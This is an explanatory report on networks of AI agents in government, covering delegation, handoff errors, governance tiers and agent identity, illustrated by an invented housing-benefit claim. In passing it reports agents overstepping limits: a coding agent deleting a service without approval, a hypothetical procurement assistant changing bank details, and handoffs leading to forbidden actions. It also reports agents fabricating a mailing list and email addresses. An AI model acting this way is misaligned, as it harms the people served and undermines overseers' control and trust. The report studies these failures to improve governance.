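# Networks of AI Agents Inside Government: Delegation, Access, Accountability and Trust

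## What networks of AI agents are and how governments use them

An AI agent is software in which a large language model plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. A network of agents, also called a multi-agent system, consists of two or more agents that can affect what the others know or do. Governments began using agents in large numbers in 2026. US Defense Department personnel built more than 100,000 in a few weeks that spring. As far as published accounts show, most of those agents work alone, each for the person who opened it. Networks, in which one agent directs others or relies on what another has written, are newer and less common. They pose an old problem of public administration in a new form. When several people or agents handle a task, someone must still be able to show who authorised it, on what information and under what law.

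### The agent loop

A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent keeps working until it has finished the task or run out of options. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, and observes the outcome, which it uses to make the next plan. Suppose an official asks an agent to confirm where a person lived in March. The agent queries a register and finds no match. Given the empty result, its model proposes a different spelling of the surname, and the next query succeeds. A fixed script would have ended at the first failure. Reid and colleagues do not consider a system an agent unless it has this loop, however good its model is.

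The model supplies only the planning. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text the model can read. Further software, called the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools, databases or a memory. An organisation can also build an approval checkpoint into the harness, so that an action waits until a person agrees to it. Breaking Defense recounted in *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) that Kiro, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, reportedly set out to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting again. Nothing in Kiro's set-up required a person's permission, and the resulting outage lasted 13 hours.

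Agents perform best where software can check their output at once, as it can with computer code. According to Reid and colleagues, they struggle more in fields such as law, where only a qualified practitioner can judge the result, and in long plans, where an early mistake affects every later step. Much government casework is arguably more like law than code, because a wrong decision on a pension, for example, does not produce an error message.

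### From one agent to several

Two agents form a network when they are linked by any channel through which one can affect the other. The link may be a structured software call, a message in ordinary language, or a file that both can read and change. Agents that run side by side without a link are not a network. The agents in a network can share the same design. An organisation can run many copies of one specification, and each running copy counts as an agent with its own working context.

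In one common arrangement, an agent called an orchestrator divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. Commercial coding tools already work this way, with several sub-agents running in parallel. The orchestrator's model decides how to divide the work while the task is under way, so nobody can know in advance exactly which sub-agents will run or what instructions they will receive.

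A fixed sequence is more predictable because developers set the order in advance. For instance, a router agent reads an incoming query and passes it to a specialist agent for tax or housing. In the fixed-sequence systems that Reid and colleagues encountered, often only one agent was active at a time, and the specialist received the full original context. This makes misunderstandings between agents unlikely, but it also makes the system less flexible.

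Agents can also affect each other's actions through shared files, without exchanging messages. For example, one official's AI assistant moves a meeting in a shared calendar, and another official's assistant reads the calendar and rebooks a flight. An organisation can end up with a network this way without anyone deciding to build one, and an inventory that lists agents one by one will not reveal it.

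### An invented case: a claim for housing support

Suppose that a tenant whose working hours have fallen applies to a benefits agency for help with the rent. The claim consists of a form, a tenancy agreement and some payslips. A caseworker gives it to an orchestrator, which directs three sub-agents:

- A records agent looks up the claimant's identity, address and income, in the agency's own files and in tax data that the agency may lawfully consult.
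- An assessment agent applies the eligibility rules to those records and works out an amount.
- A payments agent sets up the payment.

The orchestrator then reports the outcome to the caseworker.

The caseworker, as an officer of the agency, is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task or result to another. The delegation chain is the sequence of grants of authority from the caseworker through the orchestrator to the agent that finally acts. Each agent has a scope, the set of actions and data it may use for the task. Under the rule of least privilege, each agent gets only the permissions its task requires. For example, the records agent may read tax data but not move money, and the payments agent may see an account number and an amount but not the payslips.

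Developers could build the same service as a fixed sequence, or have all the agents work from a single case file. In any of these designs, testing each agent separately would miss some failures. If the records agent enters a monthly wage as a weekly one, the assessment agent can apply every rule correctly and still refuse a tenant who qualifies. Reid and colleagues argue that governance has to cover the whole network, partly because errors spread in this way and partly because some failures arise only from the interaction between agents, with no fault in any single agent.

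They identify four practices that come under strain. Attribution, the work of tracing an outcome to the agents and people who caused it, may require someone to reconstruct a chain of actions after the event. Authorisation has to cover what one agent may permit another to do. Oversight becomes harder as the volume of activity grows and as exchanges between agents become less legible to people. Evaluation has to establish whether the combination is fit for use, on top of the unsolved difficulties of testing one agent. (For the failures of single agents Reid and colleagues refer readers to other guidance, including a 2026 document from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners.)

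Human organisations have long limited what each post may do, separated the person who initiates a payment from the person who approves it, and kept audit trails. Reid and colleagues see no need to reinvent such methods for agents. But networks of agents differ from human organisations in other ways. A mistake can pass through a network faster than a supervisor can read about it. Copies of one agent all share the same flaw, whereas caseworkers would err in different ways. The threat of dismissal, which deters careless employees, has no effect on an agent that stops running when its task ends.

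### What sets a government apart from a company

Most of this would also apply to an insurance company, but a public body works under constraints that a company faces only in part. The first concerns its powers. A retailer can set its own refund rules within the general law, but a benefits agency can pay or refuse a claim only because legislation gives it that power, and the legislation often specifies which office must exercise it. A delegation chain therefore has to start from someone who holds the power, and whether software may carry out a given step depends partly on the statute.

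Government information also carries legal limits. Some of it is classified, and a reader needs both a clearance and a reason to see it. Much more is unclassified but may be used only for certain purposes. For example, a benefits agency may be allowed to check a claimant's income against tax records but forbidden to use those records for anything else. Being on the same government network therefore does not by itself give two agents a right to each other's data.

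Public bodies must also keep records of official business so that auditors, courts, legislators and historians can find out what happened. In the housing case, the final letter to the tenant would be a poor record by itself, because someone looking into the decision would also want to know which data the records agent retrieved, what it passed on, and which version of the rules the assessment agent applied.

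Finally, people can appeal. A tenant who has lost a benefits claim cannot turn to another agency the way a dissatisfied customer can usually turn to another firm, so the law gives people rights to reasons, to review and often to a hearing. The agency must then defend its decision to someone who can overturn it, and the fact that the assessment agent returned a refusal would not count as a reason.

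### Agents in use in 2026

The largest published numbers come from the US Defense Department, which the present administration calls the Department of War. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its workforce access to commercial AI models, and some months later it added Agent Designer, a Google tool. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, all 3 million personnel, even those without coding experience, can use the tool to make assistants that carry out multi-step tasks, and can share these assistants with their teams.

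Users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had built over 103,000 agents by mid-April 2026 and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions, an unnamed Pentagon official told Breaking Defense. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, publicly gave the figure of 100,000 on 23 April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Glassman said this took two weeks, while the unnamed official said just under five. In June, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office reported over 1.6 million users and "hundreds of thousands of AI agents" in the platform's first six months, in *CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil* (2026). Harper (2026) reported 1.7 million users in September, about 500,000 of whom used generative AI nearly every day, in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes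 forward*.

These figures count the agents built, not how much they are used. The official put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week, where a session is one user using one agent once. That is fewer than two sessions a week for each agent, and since a popular agent may account for thousands, a large share of the rest may have had little or no use. Typical tasks are modest, such as drafting an after-action report, estimating what an operation would require, describing images or analysing financial data, and a person is supposed to review the draft before it is sent on. The agents' authority to operate, a US official's formal acceptance of the risk of running an information system, covers only unclassified work. Some of the agents may not run the full loop that Reid and colleagues require of an agent.

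None of the published figures counts agents that direct other agents. A hundred thousand assistants that each take instructions only from the person who opened them are not a network of that size. Some may still be linked through files. If one assistant drafts a report and another later summarises it, an error in the draft can reach readers of the summary. Connecting agents deliberately appears to be the next stage. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that it was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping the workflows they take part in. Stanley's stated concern was computing capacity. Another official, James Mazol, said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks, where a careless link between agents would have far more serious consequences.

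The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) aims to have its officers manage teams of AI agents. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, predicted on 9 April 2026 that they would do so within a decade, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He also said the agency would place AI "coworkers" in its analytics platforms in the coming years. These would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, while analysts would still do the thinking. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

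Civilian science seems to be closer to working networks. *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reported on 3 December that the US Energy Department was already deploying agents across its national laboratories and working toward a broader network, according to Darío Gil, its undersecretary for science. The work is part of the Genesis Mission, a research programme that a presidential order established in November 2025. Its planned computing platform is meant, among other things, to "create AI agents to test new hypotheses, automate research workflows", according to a passage quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In its first year the mission took in 297 research projects at 369 institutions, with 20 federal agencies participating, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). These figures do not show how many agents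 the programme runs.

At SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, a team of agents is helping researchers find ways to recover nickel, cobalt and other metals from used lithium-ion batteries, GovCIO Media & Research reported in *What Battery Recycling Could Tell Us About AI’s Role in Experimentation*. The system is designed as a network, with agents in different roles, such as searching the scientific literature and developing hypotheses. Researchers control when its output leads to physical action. They choose which experiments to run, carry them out, and feed the results back so that the system can refine its recommendations. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) describe Osprey, an agent system for operating particle accelerators that gives operators quicker access to the settings that control the machine. The department had installed it at eight facilities by March.

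Army Cyber Command has sought a platform for cyber operations in which AI agents would move through an adversary's computer systems on their own and "neutralize" targets there, according to documents described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). The command circulated its requirements for the platform, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, to potential contractors. The documents are evidence that it intended to acquire such a system, but they don't show that it has used one.

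### How rare deliberate networks are

Companies, like governments, may run several agents without connecting them. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents, and found that organisations rarely designed their agents to coordinate. The exceptions were coding tools that start their own worker agents, and assistants that encountered each other through shared documents, calendars or code. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions, although vendors such as ServiceNow already sell orchestrators for that purpose.

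This is limited evidence for a general claim. The report thanks ten people for the consultations, names only commercial sectors, and describes its findings as a snapshot of a fast-moving field. Its findings do match the public record of government use, which shows many single assistants and few working teams of agents. The housing case, which includes a payments agent, is therefore more ambitious than most of the systems in either the report or the public record.

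### Three tiers of governance

How much an organisation can do about a network depends on who else has agents in it. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. It sets their objectives and permissions, runs the systems they communicate on, and can change or stop any of them. It trusts the agents because it deployed them. The housing case as first described is an example, since the orchestrator and all three sub-agents belong to the benefits agency.

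Federated governance begins when several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Suppose the tax authority stops letting the records agent query its database and has its own agent answer the requests instead. The benefits agency can then no longer inspect or halt everything that affects its decision, and has to rely on the agreement and on whatever shared infrastructure enforces it. Two departments of the same government will often fit this tier better than the first, because they have separate powers, budgets and legal duties. The same is probably true of a network that spans the Energy Department's laboratories and their many partner institutions.

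In open environments, no central authority can bind the participants. An organisation has to distrust them by default, and contain and verify each interaction. The risks accumulate from tier to tier, so an agency that deals with unknown outside agents still has all the problems of its own agents.

Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a higher tier by deciding to operate there, whatever its technical capability. But they also warn that a system built for human customers may be in the wrong tier if a customer uses an agent, and this warning weakens the rule. If the tenant has a personal agent fill in the form and answer the agency's follow-up questions, an agent that the agency does not govern has joined the network without any decision by the agency. A company could refuse such customers, but a benefits agency has to consider a claim from anyone who may be entitled, and it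 may have no reliable way of telling that software wrote the answers.

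## How agents pass work to one another and where errors enter

In the housing case, the assessment agent works from what the records agent wrote about the tenant and the payslips, without seeing either. Most of what can go wrong between two agents comes from this arrangement, because the receiving agent has to treat a short account as if it were the evidence and usually has no reason to doubt it.

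### One handoff, step by step

Suppose the tenant earns £620 a fortnight, but the scanned payslips cut off the pay period dates. The orchestrator asks the records agent to confirm identity, address and income. The records agent searches the registers, reads the scans and writes, "Identity and address confirmed. Recent payslips show earnings of £620, consistent with the claim form." This message is true, but it omits the failed searches and the cropped scan, which remain only in the records agent's working context.

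The orchestrator forwards the text. The harness places it in the assessment agent's context, beside the eligibility rules and an instruction to calculate an award. The rules use monthly income. Most payslips the agency handles are weekly, so the assessment agent's model treats this one as weekly and arrives at about £2,690 a month, when the true figure is about £1,340. It returns "Not eligible: income above the limit." The caseworker reads a clear result that does not show that the model guessed the pay period.

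Reid and colleagues list several ways these exchanges fail. The sender may be wrong, the receiver may misread a correct message, an agent may act against the reasoning it gave the others, or a group may drift from its objective over many rounds. The payslip case is another kind of failure, in which the sender omits something and the receiver fills the gap instead of asking. Agents do this even when they could look up the answer. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, sorted the tasks that a model failed in all three attempts by cause. In the largest group, 21.9%, the agent acted on an assumption without reading the data supplied. An agent that has only a summary is worse off, because the data are elsewhere.

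### What the protocols standardise

Two open protocols standardise much of how agents connect to tools and to one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, covers connections to tools and data sources. A tool's developer publishes its name, a description and an input schema, a machine-readable list of the fields the tool accepts, their types and which are compulsory. The developer can also publish an output schema. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts, covers exchanges between agents that different organisations may have built. An agent lists its skills on a published card, and another agent sends it a message that opens a task. The task has a status, such as working, completed or waiting for more input.

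As Gwen Davis argues in GitHub's *Multi-agent workflows often fail. Here's how to engineer ones that don't* (2026), agents using MCP cannot invent fields or omit required inputs, because validation happens before the tool runs. But validation can reject a missing pay period only if someone made that field required, and it will accept "weekly" for a tenant who is paid fortnightly. A2A constrains content even less, because a message can be ordinary prose. Neither protocol specifies what a complete housing claim contains, which facts the receiver must check for itself, or what happens when two agents' records conflict.

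*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of these gaps with recent models. It covers more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent had its own private documents and its own principal, and could reach the others only by message. Replacing A2A with a plain relay made no systematic difference to the outcomes, but the content of the messages did matter. Sometimes one agent told another a fact that neither included in the record it filed. Some lead agents reported documents as "not provided" when an agent they had never contacted held them. Whether they made contact depended mostly on whether the task named the missing document. Lead agents also often filed their work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

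### A paragraph and a form

The deployer can close part of this gap with a structured handoff, in which the sender fills in a fixed form and software checks it before the receiver starts work. For the housing claim, the income part of the form might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Gross pay | £620 |
| Pay period (required) | *empty* |
| Source | Payslips 1 and 2, as scanned |
| Date of retrieval | 3 March |

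The records agent has the same information and the same cropped scan as before, but the harness finds a required field empty and returns the form before the assessment agent can guess. The records agent can then look for the employer's filing with the tax authority or ask the caseworker to contact the tenant. Reid and colleagues give a similar example, in which a travel-booking agent receives a plain request, assumes that a contractor is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty departure field would have stopped the booking.

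The form works only if its designer foresaw that pay periods vary and the sending agent is allowed to leave the field empty. A model instructed to complete every field may well supply "weekly" itself, and the guess then looks like data. Requiring a source for each value makes such guesses harder to make, or at least easier to discover later. The date of each value matters too, because a correct income figure from March can produce a wrong award in June. *ContractBench* (2026), which tests whether agents correctly preserve values they have observed, found that weaker models mostly failed by using a wrong value, while the strongest it tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6, mostly failed by using a value after it had expired.

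Forms also drop information they have no field for, such as a tenant's warning that a former partner must not learn the new address. A free-text field for exceptions solves this problem but reintroduces prose, so a cautious design would send any claim that uses the field to a person.

### How a requirement turns into a remark

Sometimes a summary still mentions a restriction but omits that it is binding. Suppose the records agent finds that the landlord has not signed the tenancy agreement, and that the agency may not pay until the landlord confirms it. After a summary or two, this becomes "landlord's signature outstanding", and the payments agent pays because the text no longer includes the instruction to wait.

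*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of loss. In each of 1,296 episodes, one model call correctly identified a condition that blocked an action, such as a missing approval for sharing a document. A second call rewrote the finding as a handoff, and a third chose an action from the handoff without seeing the underlying policy. When the finding was passed on unchanged, no forbidden action followed. When the handoff left the approval for the next agent to sort out, 60.8% of episodes ended in a forbidden action. Repeated compression weakened the condition in 97.2% of handoffs, though only 31.9% led to a forbidden action.

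Those rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary agency would see the problem, because the tasks were synthetic, the experimenters chose rewriting conditions likely to weaken the finding, and they set up the acting model to treat a caveat as no obstacle. Sun and colleagues' repair test is more informative. They took 64 damaged handoffs and restored four fields: that the action must stop, what condition remains unmet, who can resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When they restored only the other three fields and left out the stop label, the rate was 7.0%, which suggests that the plain word "stop" helps even when the rest of the information is present.

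Telling the acting model to check for authorisation was almost as effective, with 1.6% forbidden actions, but it did not correct the handoff itself. This makes it a clearly worse option for a public body. The agent may correctly withhold a payment today, but the case file still describes a legal condition as a minor unfinished task, and the next agent or auditor will read it that way.

### Where failures begin

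The best-known classification of failures in these systems comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed it by closely analysing 150 traces, the step-by-step logs of what agents wrote and did, and then assembled a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven popular frameworks. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories:

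- **System design**, about 44% of failures. Agents ignored the task's specification, for example, repeated steps or did not recognise when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents**, about 32%. Agents failed to ask for clarification, withheld information, strayed from the task or acted against their own stated reasoning.
- **Task verification**, about 24%. The system finished too early, or checked its result badly or not at all.

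These figures are shares of the failures, so they do not measure how often a system fails. They suggest that better handoffs can prevent only some failures, since the largest category concerns how developers set up the system and its task. Verification failures can also be hard to detect. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal, so an agency that watches only for crashes will miss them.

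A smaller study, *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025), examined where errors start in a sequence of three models. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the task after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions and recorded the answer at each stage. He concluded that the planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong 40.5% of the time as planner, and Gemini was wrong 7.4% of the time.

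Two features of the study's design make that conclusion less certain. The "plan" was a proposed answer, so a bad plan for a long investigation may have different effects. If all three agents got a question wrong, the scoring assigned the failure to the planner, although the question may have been too hard for any of them.

In Barrak's study, later agents could correct many of a weak planner's errors, especially when they ran on stronger models, but they barely reduced the number of errors after a strong planner. On the exam questions, GPT-4o as planner gave 213 wrong first answers, and the pipelines it started ended with about 84 wrong final answers. Gemini gave 58, and its pipelines ended with 57. Reid and colleagues conclude from Barrak that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. The published repair rates, between about 1% and 10%, look low, but they appear to be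 shares of all questions, including those that needed no repair.

Barrak also compared simple pipelines with ones that had defined roles and a structured handoff. The structured version was more accurate in 17 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in five, by at most 2.3 points. The largest gain was on programming questions, where the accuracy of three copies of Claude rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. Because the roles and the handoff format changed together, the format alone may not explain the gains.

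These models are now old, and the 2026 studies use different designs, so they test the earlier findings only indirectly. The results of Shekkizhar and colleagues are consistent with Barrak's on the importance of the first agent. Changing the lead agent altered scores significantly, while changing the specialists produced about as many wins as losses. Part of this difference is an artefact, because the scoring judged the document that the lead agent wrote. No agent in any run went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they checked facts only where the surrounding system forced them to. Much of the analysis relied on automated tagging, which may have missed a few exceptions. Still, an agency would be unwise to count on a better model to check facts without being required to.

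### The contact list that did not exist

A public experiment in 2025 showed how an invented fact can become established in a network. In the AI Village, run by the group AI Digest, several models each have their own computer and talk in a shared chat. Four of them were organising an event in San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that it had made up, and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the list, and made an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

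All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the missing contacts, although several people told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the help desk. According to AI Digest's log of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a staff member told the agents that one of them had probably invented the list and that they had all then recorded it in their memories.

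The empty file made the story harder to correct. A claim in a chat has a visible author, but a file with a specific name and number looks like independent evidence that it once had contents. The four memories also looked independent, though all of them came from one remark. In the housing form, a rule set in advance what an empty pay period meant and what had to happen next. The agents in the Village had no such rule and treated the empty file as lost data.

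The same thing could happen in a benefits agency where several agents can edit a case file. One agent creates a document called "Landlord confirmation" as a placeholder, and another lists it as evidence. Provenance, a record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it, would let the second agent's harness reject a document that has no source outside the network.

The evidence from the Village is anecdotal, and its 2025 models were weaker than today's, but the fabrication persisted for at least one more model generation. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Claude agents there, including Sonnet 4.5, later tried to send about 300 emails to charities and journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications, and only a few dozen were delivered because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

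### Ten handoffs at 98%

Small error rates add up over many handoffs. If a case needs *n* handoffs, each goes right with probability *p*, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, then the whole case goes right with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten handoffs that are each 98% reliable, this is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one case in five goes wrong. The housing case can reach ten handoffs. Work passes from the caseworker to the orchestrator, out to three sub-agents and back, and then to the caseworker again, which makes eight. A question to the records agent and its answer add two more.

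If a check after each handoff catches 80% of errors, and someone correctly repairs whatever it catches, the error rate per handoff falls from 2% to 0.4% and overall reliability rises to 0.996¹⁰, about 96%. A single check at the end with the same catch rate would give the same overall reliability, because it catches 80% of the 18% of cases that went wrong. But it comes after the payments agent has acted, and whoever finds the error has to trace it back through ten handoffs. Checking every handoff also interrupts sound claims. If each check wrongly stops 1% of good handoffs, almost one sound claim in ten will be stopped somewhere.

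Failures at different steps are rarely independent. With ten steps that each fail in 2% of cases, overall reliability can lie anywhere between 80%, if no two failures fall on the same case, and 98%, if all of them fall on the same cases. The 82% figure, which assumes independence, is close to the bottom of that range. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents using computers, Claude Opus 5 passed 63.0% of the individual checks. If failures were independent, it would have passed 10.8% of whole tasks, but it passed 25.2%. All 15 models in the benchmark showed the same pattern. The benchmark measures checks within a task, not handoffs, but the same pattern is plausible for payslips. A tenant with one employer and a regular wage would be processed correctly at every step, while one with three employers and irregular hours would cause errors at several. The agency's average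 would then look better than the 82% calculation predicts, but the errors would fall repeatedly on the same kind of claimant.

Clustering also weakens the checks. Suppose half of all errors come from a misreading that the checking agent shares, perhaps because it runs on the same model. If it catches only 20% of those errors but still catches 80% of the rest, its overall catch rate drops to 50%, and the ten-step chain's success rate drops to about 90%. A range check in ordinary code, or a query to the original register, is less likely to repeat the misreading.

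The starting figure of 98% needs evidence as well. *Claw-Eval* ran each task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded at least once on 91.3% of the general tasks but all three times on only 75.2%, a wider gap than its predecessor's. An agency that tries each case only once in a pilot can easily overestimate how consistently an agent will succeed.

### Whether to use several agents at all

Removing a handoff removes a place where errors can enter, so the obvious response is to use a single agent, or no agent. There is decent evidence for this. Cemri, Pan and colleagues began their study because multi-agent systems often showed only minimal gains over single agents on popular benchmarks. In Barrak's tests, Gemini alone scored 92.4% on the exam questions, and three Geminis in a structured pipeline scored 93.5%. Both scored 99.2% on the programming questions. The structured pipelines cost roughly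 two to three times as much as the simple single-model runs and took much longer.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct but also gives reason to doubt that more agents are better. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran 180 contract negotiations, in which teams of four agents did worse than teams of two. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced a confident forecast because no later stage checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case in the paper, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

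The evidence for using several agents is narrower. Three copies of GPT-4o in Barrak's structured pipeline scored 77.2% on the exam questions, against 43.7% for one copy, so an organisation restricted to a weak model may gain from several passes. The planner's first answers were already right 59.5% of the time, however, so the prompts explain part of the gain. Single-agent comparisons also depend on one agent having access to everything it needs. Shekkizhar and colleagues built scenarios in which no agent could finish alone, because each held documents or credentials that the others could not have. Governments often face this situation. For example, a tax authority may be allowed to answer a question about a tenant's income but not to hand over the file. Giving a single agent all the data would then be unlawful, however accurate the agent was.

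Separate powers do not always require separate agents. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider first whether a fixed workflow would do. In the housing case, reading a cropped payslip and deciding where else to look is work for an agent. Ordinary software can apply a published income limit the same way every time, and it can set up a payment once an authorised officer has approved the amount. The service would still separate assessing from paying, but it would contain one agent and only one handoff where a model's prose could hide a missing fact. The form with the empty pay period already protects that handoff.

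## Giving each agent an identity and a record of its actions

A required field can catch a missing pay period before the claim reaches the assessment agent, but it does not help an official who learns six months later that the agency wrongly refused a tenant and has to find out how. That official needs to know which agents handled the claim, on whose behalf, and what each one read and did. Access logs can provide this information only if every agent has its own identity, and many agents now work under someone else's.

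### Shared accounts and borrowed passwords

A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose the benefits agency already has one for a nightly batch job and, to save time, connects all three sub-agents through it. The tax authority's log will show that this account read the tenant's income record at 10:14, but not who or what was using the account. It may have been the records agent, which was allowed to read the record, or the assessment agent, which was not. It may also have been the batch job, or a developer who knew the password.

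*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry gives a procurement assistant an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the assistant has placed orders beyond its authority, awarded contracts without competition and changed suppliers' bank details. The evidence consists of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which is enough on its own to establish clearly what happened, and nobody is named as responsible for the agent.

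The shortcuts in this invented case are common. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's security guidance, described them in an August 2026 post, *Back to the Future*. It reports that people now routinely give agents their own personal or work credentials. If the caseworker does this, the log names her for the agent's actions as well as her own. She cannot prove that the agent sent a particular query, and she could also blame the agent for a query she sent herself. The log lacks what security engineers call non-repudiation, which means that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it later.

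An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account causes the same confusion, and it can usually open whatever the employee can. Agents can also obtain passwords by asking for them. MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation that asks the user for more input, and its specification warns against using it to request sensitive information.

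Static API keys, the long strings that programs present to gain access to a service, do not identify who is using them. Anyone who copies a key can use it, and NIST notes that keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

### Model, design or running instance

Before the agency can issue identities, it has to decide what counts as one agent. It can't count each model as one agent, because the records agent and the assessment agent may run on the same model, along with thousands of agents elsewhere.

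An agent's design, meaning its instructions, tools and model version, is a more useful unit for management than a single running copy. If version 3 of a records agent misreads fortnightly payslips, the agency can look up every claim that version 3 handled. But forty copies of version 3 may be running at the same time, with only one handling a particular tenant's claim. To trace that claim, the agency needs a log that records which copy handled it.

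The agency therefore needs an identity for the design and another for each instance, with a link between them. Entrust, which sells identity products, recommends this arrangement in its *Agentic AI Reference Architecture*, with a template for each class of agent and a unique identity for each running copy. NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), leaves open whether the details attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as the task. With two linked identities, the agency can attach fixed details to the design and temporary ones to the instance.

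Agents with a memory are harder to classify. If the harness stops a records agent on Friday and restarts it on Monday with the same memory file, Monday's run can repeat a mistake that Friday's run saved there. The agency can treat Monday's run as a new instance, but the log must then identify the memory file that the run loaded, or an investigator will see an error with no apparent origin.

### Registration and a named owner

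An agent's identity begins with an entry in a register. The records agent's entry would give the design and its version, the model, the purpose, the tools it connects to and a named owner. The owner, perhaps the manager of the housing benefit system, looks after the agent in every claim, while the caseworker is the principal for one claim. Entrust recommends naming both a business owner and a technical owner. That seems sensible for a public body, where the person who understands the eligibility rules rarely maintains the software. Naming them does not settle who is legally accountable. If the owner leaves, the agency should appoint another or suspend the agent.

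Registering agents by hand would not have kept up with the users of GenAI.mil. On a platform like that, the tool that builds an agent would also have to register it, probably with the builder as its first owner.

The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) can carry changes in the register to other systems. It is a standard set of web calls and data formats for creating, updating and removing accounts. When the agency registers the records agent, its directory can use SCIM to open the accounts the agent needs in the case system and the population register, and later to close them when the agency retires the agent. Booth and colleagues point out that SCIM provides neither authentication nor authorisation. It probably suits agent designs, which last for months, better than instances that last for minutes.

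### Credentials and authentication

A running instance must be able to prove that it is the agent in the register. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for giving running software a cryptographic identity, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. When the harness starts a records agent, the new instance requests an identity from SPIRE. SPIRE verifies the instance without a password, by checking facts observable from outside, such as which machine the process runs on and which software image it was started from. If these match a registered design, SPIRE issues a certificate that ties the agent's name to a public key, and the instance keeps the matching private key.

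When the orchestrator contacts the records agent, each presents its certificate and checks that an authority it trusts signed the other's. Each also signs fresh data with its private key to prove that it holds the key and has not merely copied the certificate. An ordinary bearer token lacks this protection and works for anyone who presents it. NIST recommends an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which adds a similar check to tokens and protects against many kinds of token theft.

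This method has two weaknesses for agents. Organisations commonly give every copy of a service the same SPIFFE name, which does little harm when the copies are interchangeable web servers. To tell copies of an agent apart, the agency would have to add an instance identifier to the name or record each certificate's serial number. SPIRE also checks only what the local platform can detect, so if an agent calls a model that a vendor hosts elsewhere, the vendor could change the model without affecting SPIRE's checks. The log should therefore record the model version that the vendor reports with each response.

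When the caseworker signs in through OpenID Connect, an identity provider issues a signed token containing her identity, the issuer, the intended application and an expiry time. The orchestrator's harness can keep a record of this token as evidence that she started the work. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard for authorisation tokens that MCP also uses.

With these standards, the tax authority can verify that a registered records agent sent a request and that a signed-in caseworker began the task. The standards don't establish whether the agent may read this tenant's income, which depends on the authority delegated to it. They also don't show that an agent's messages are accurate, so an authenticated records agent can still leave out the pay period.

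### Renewal and removal

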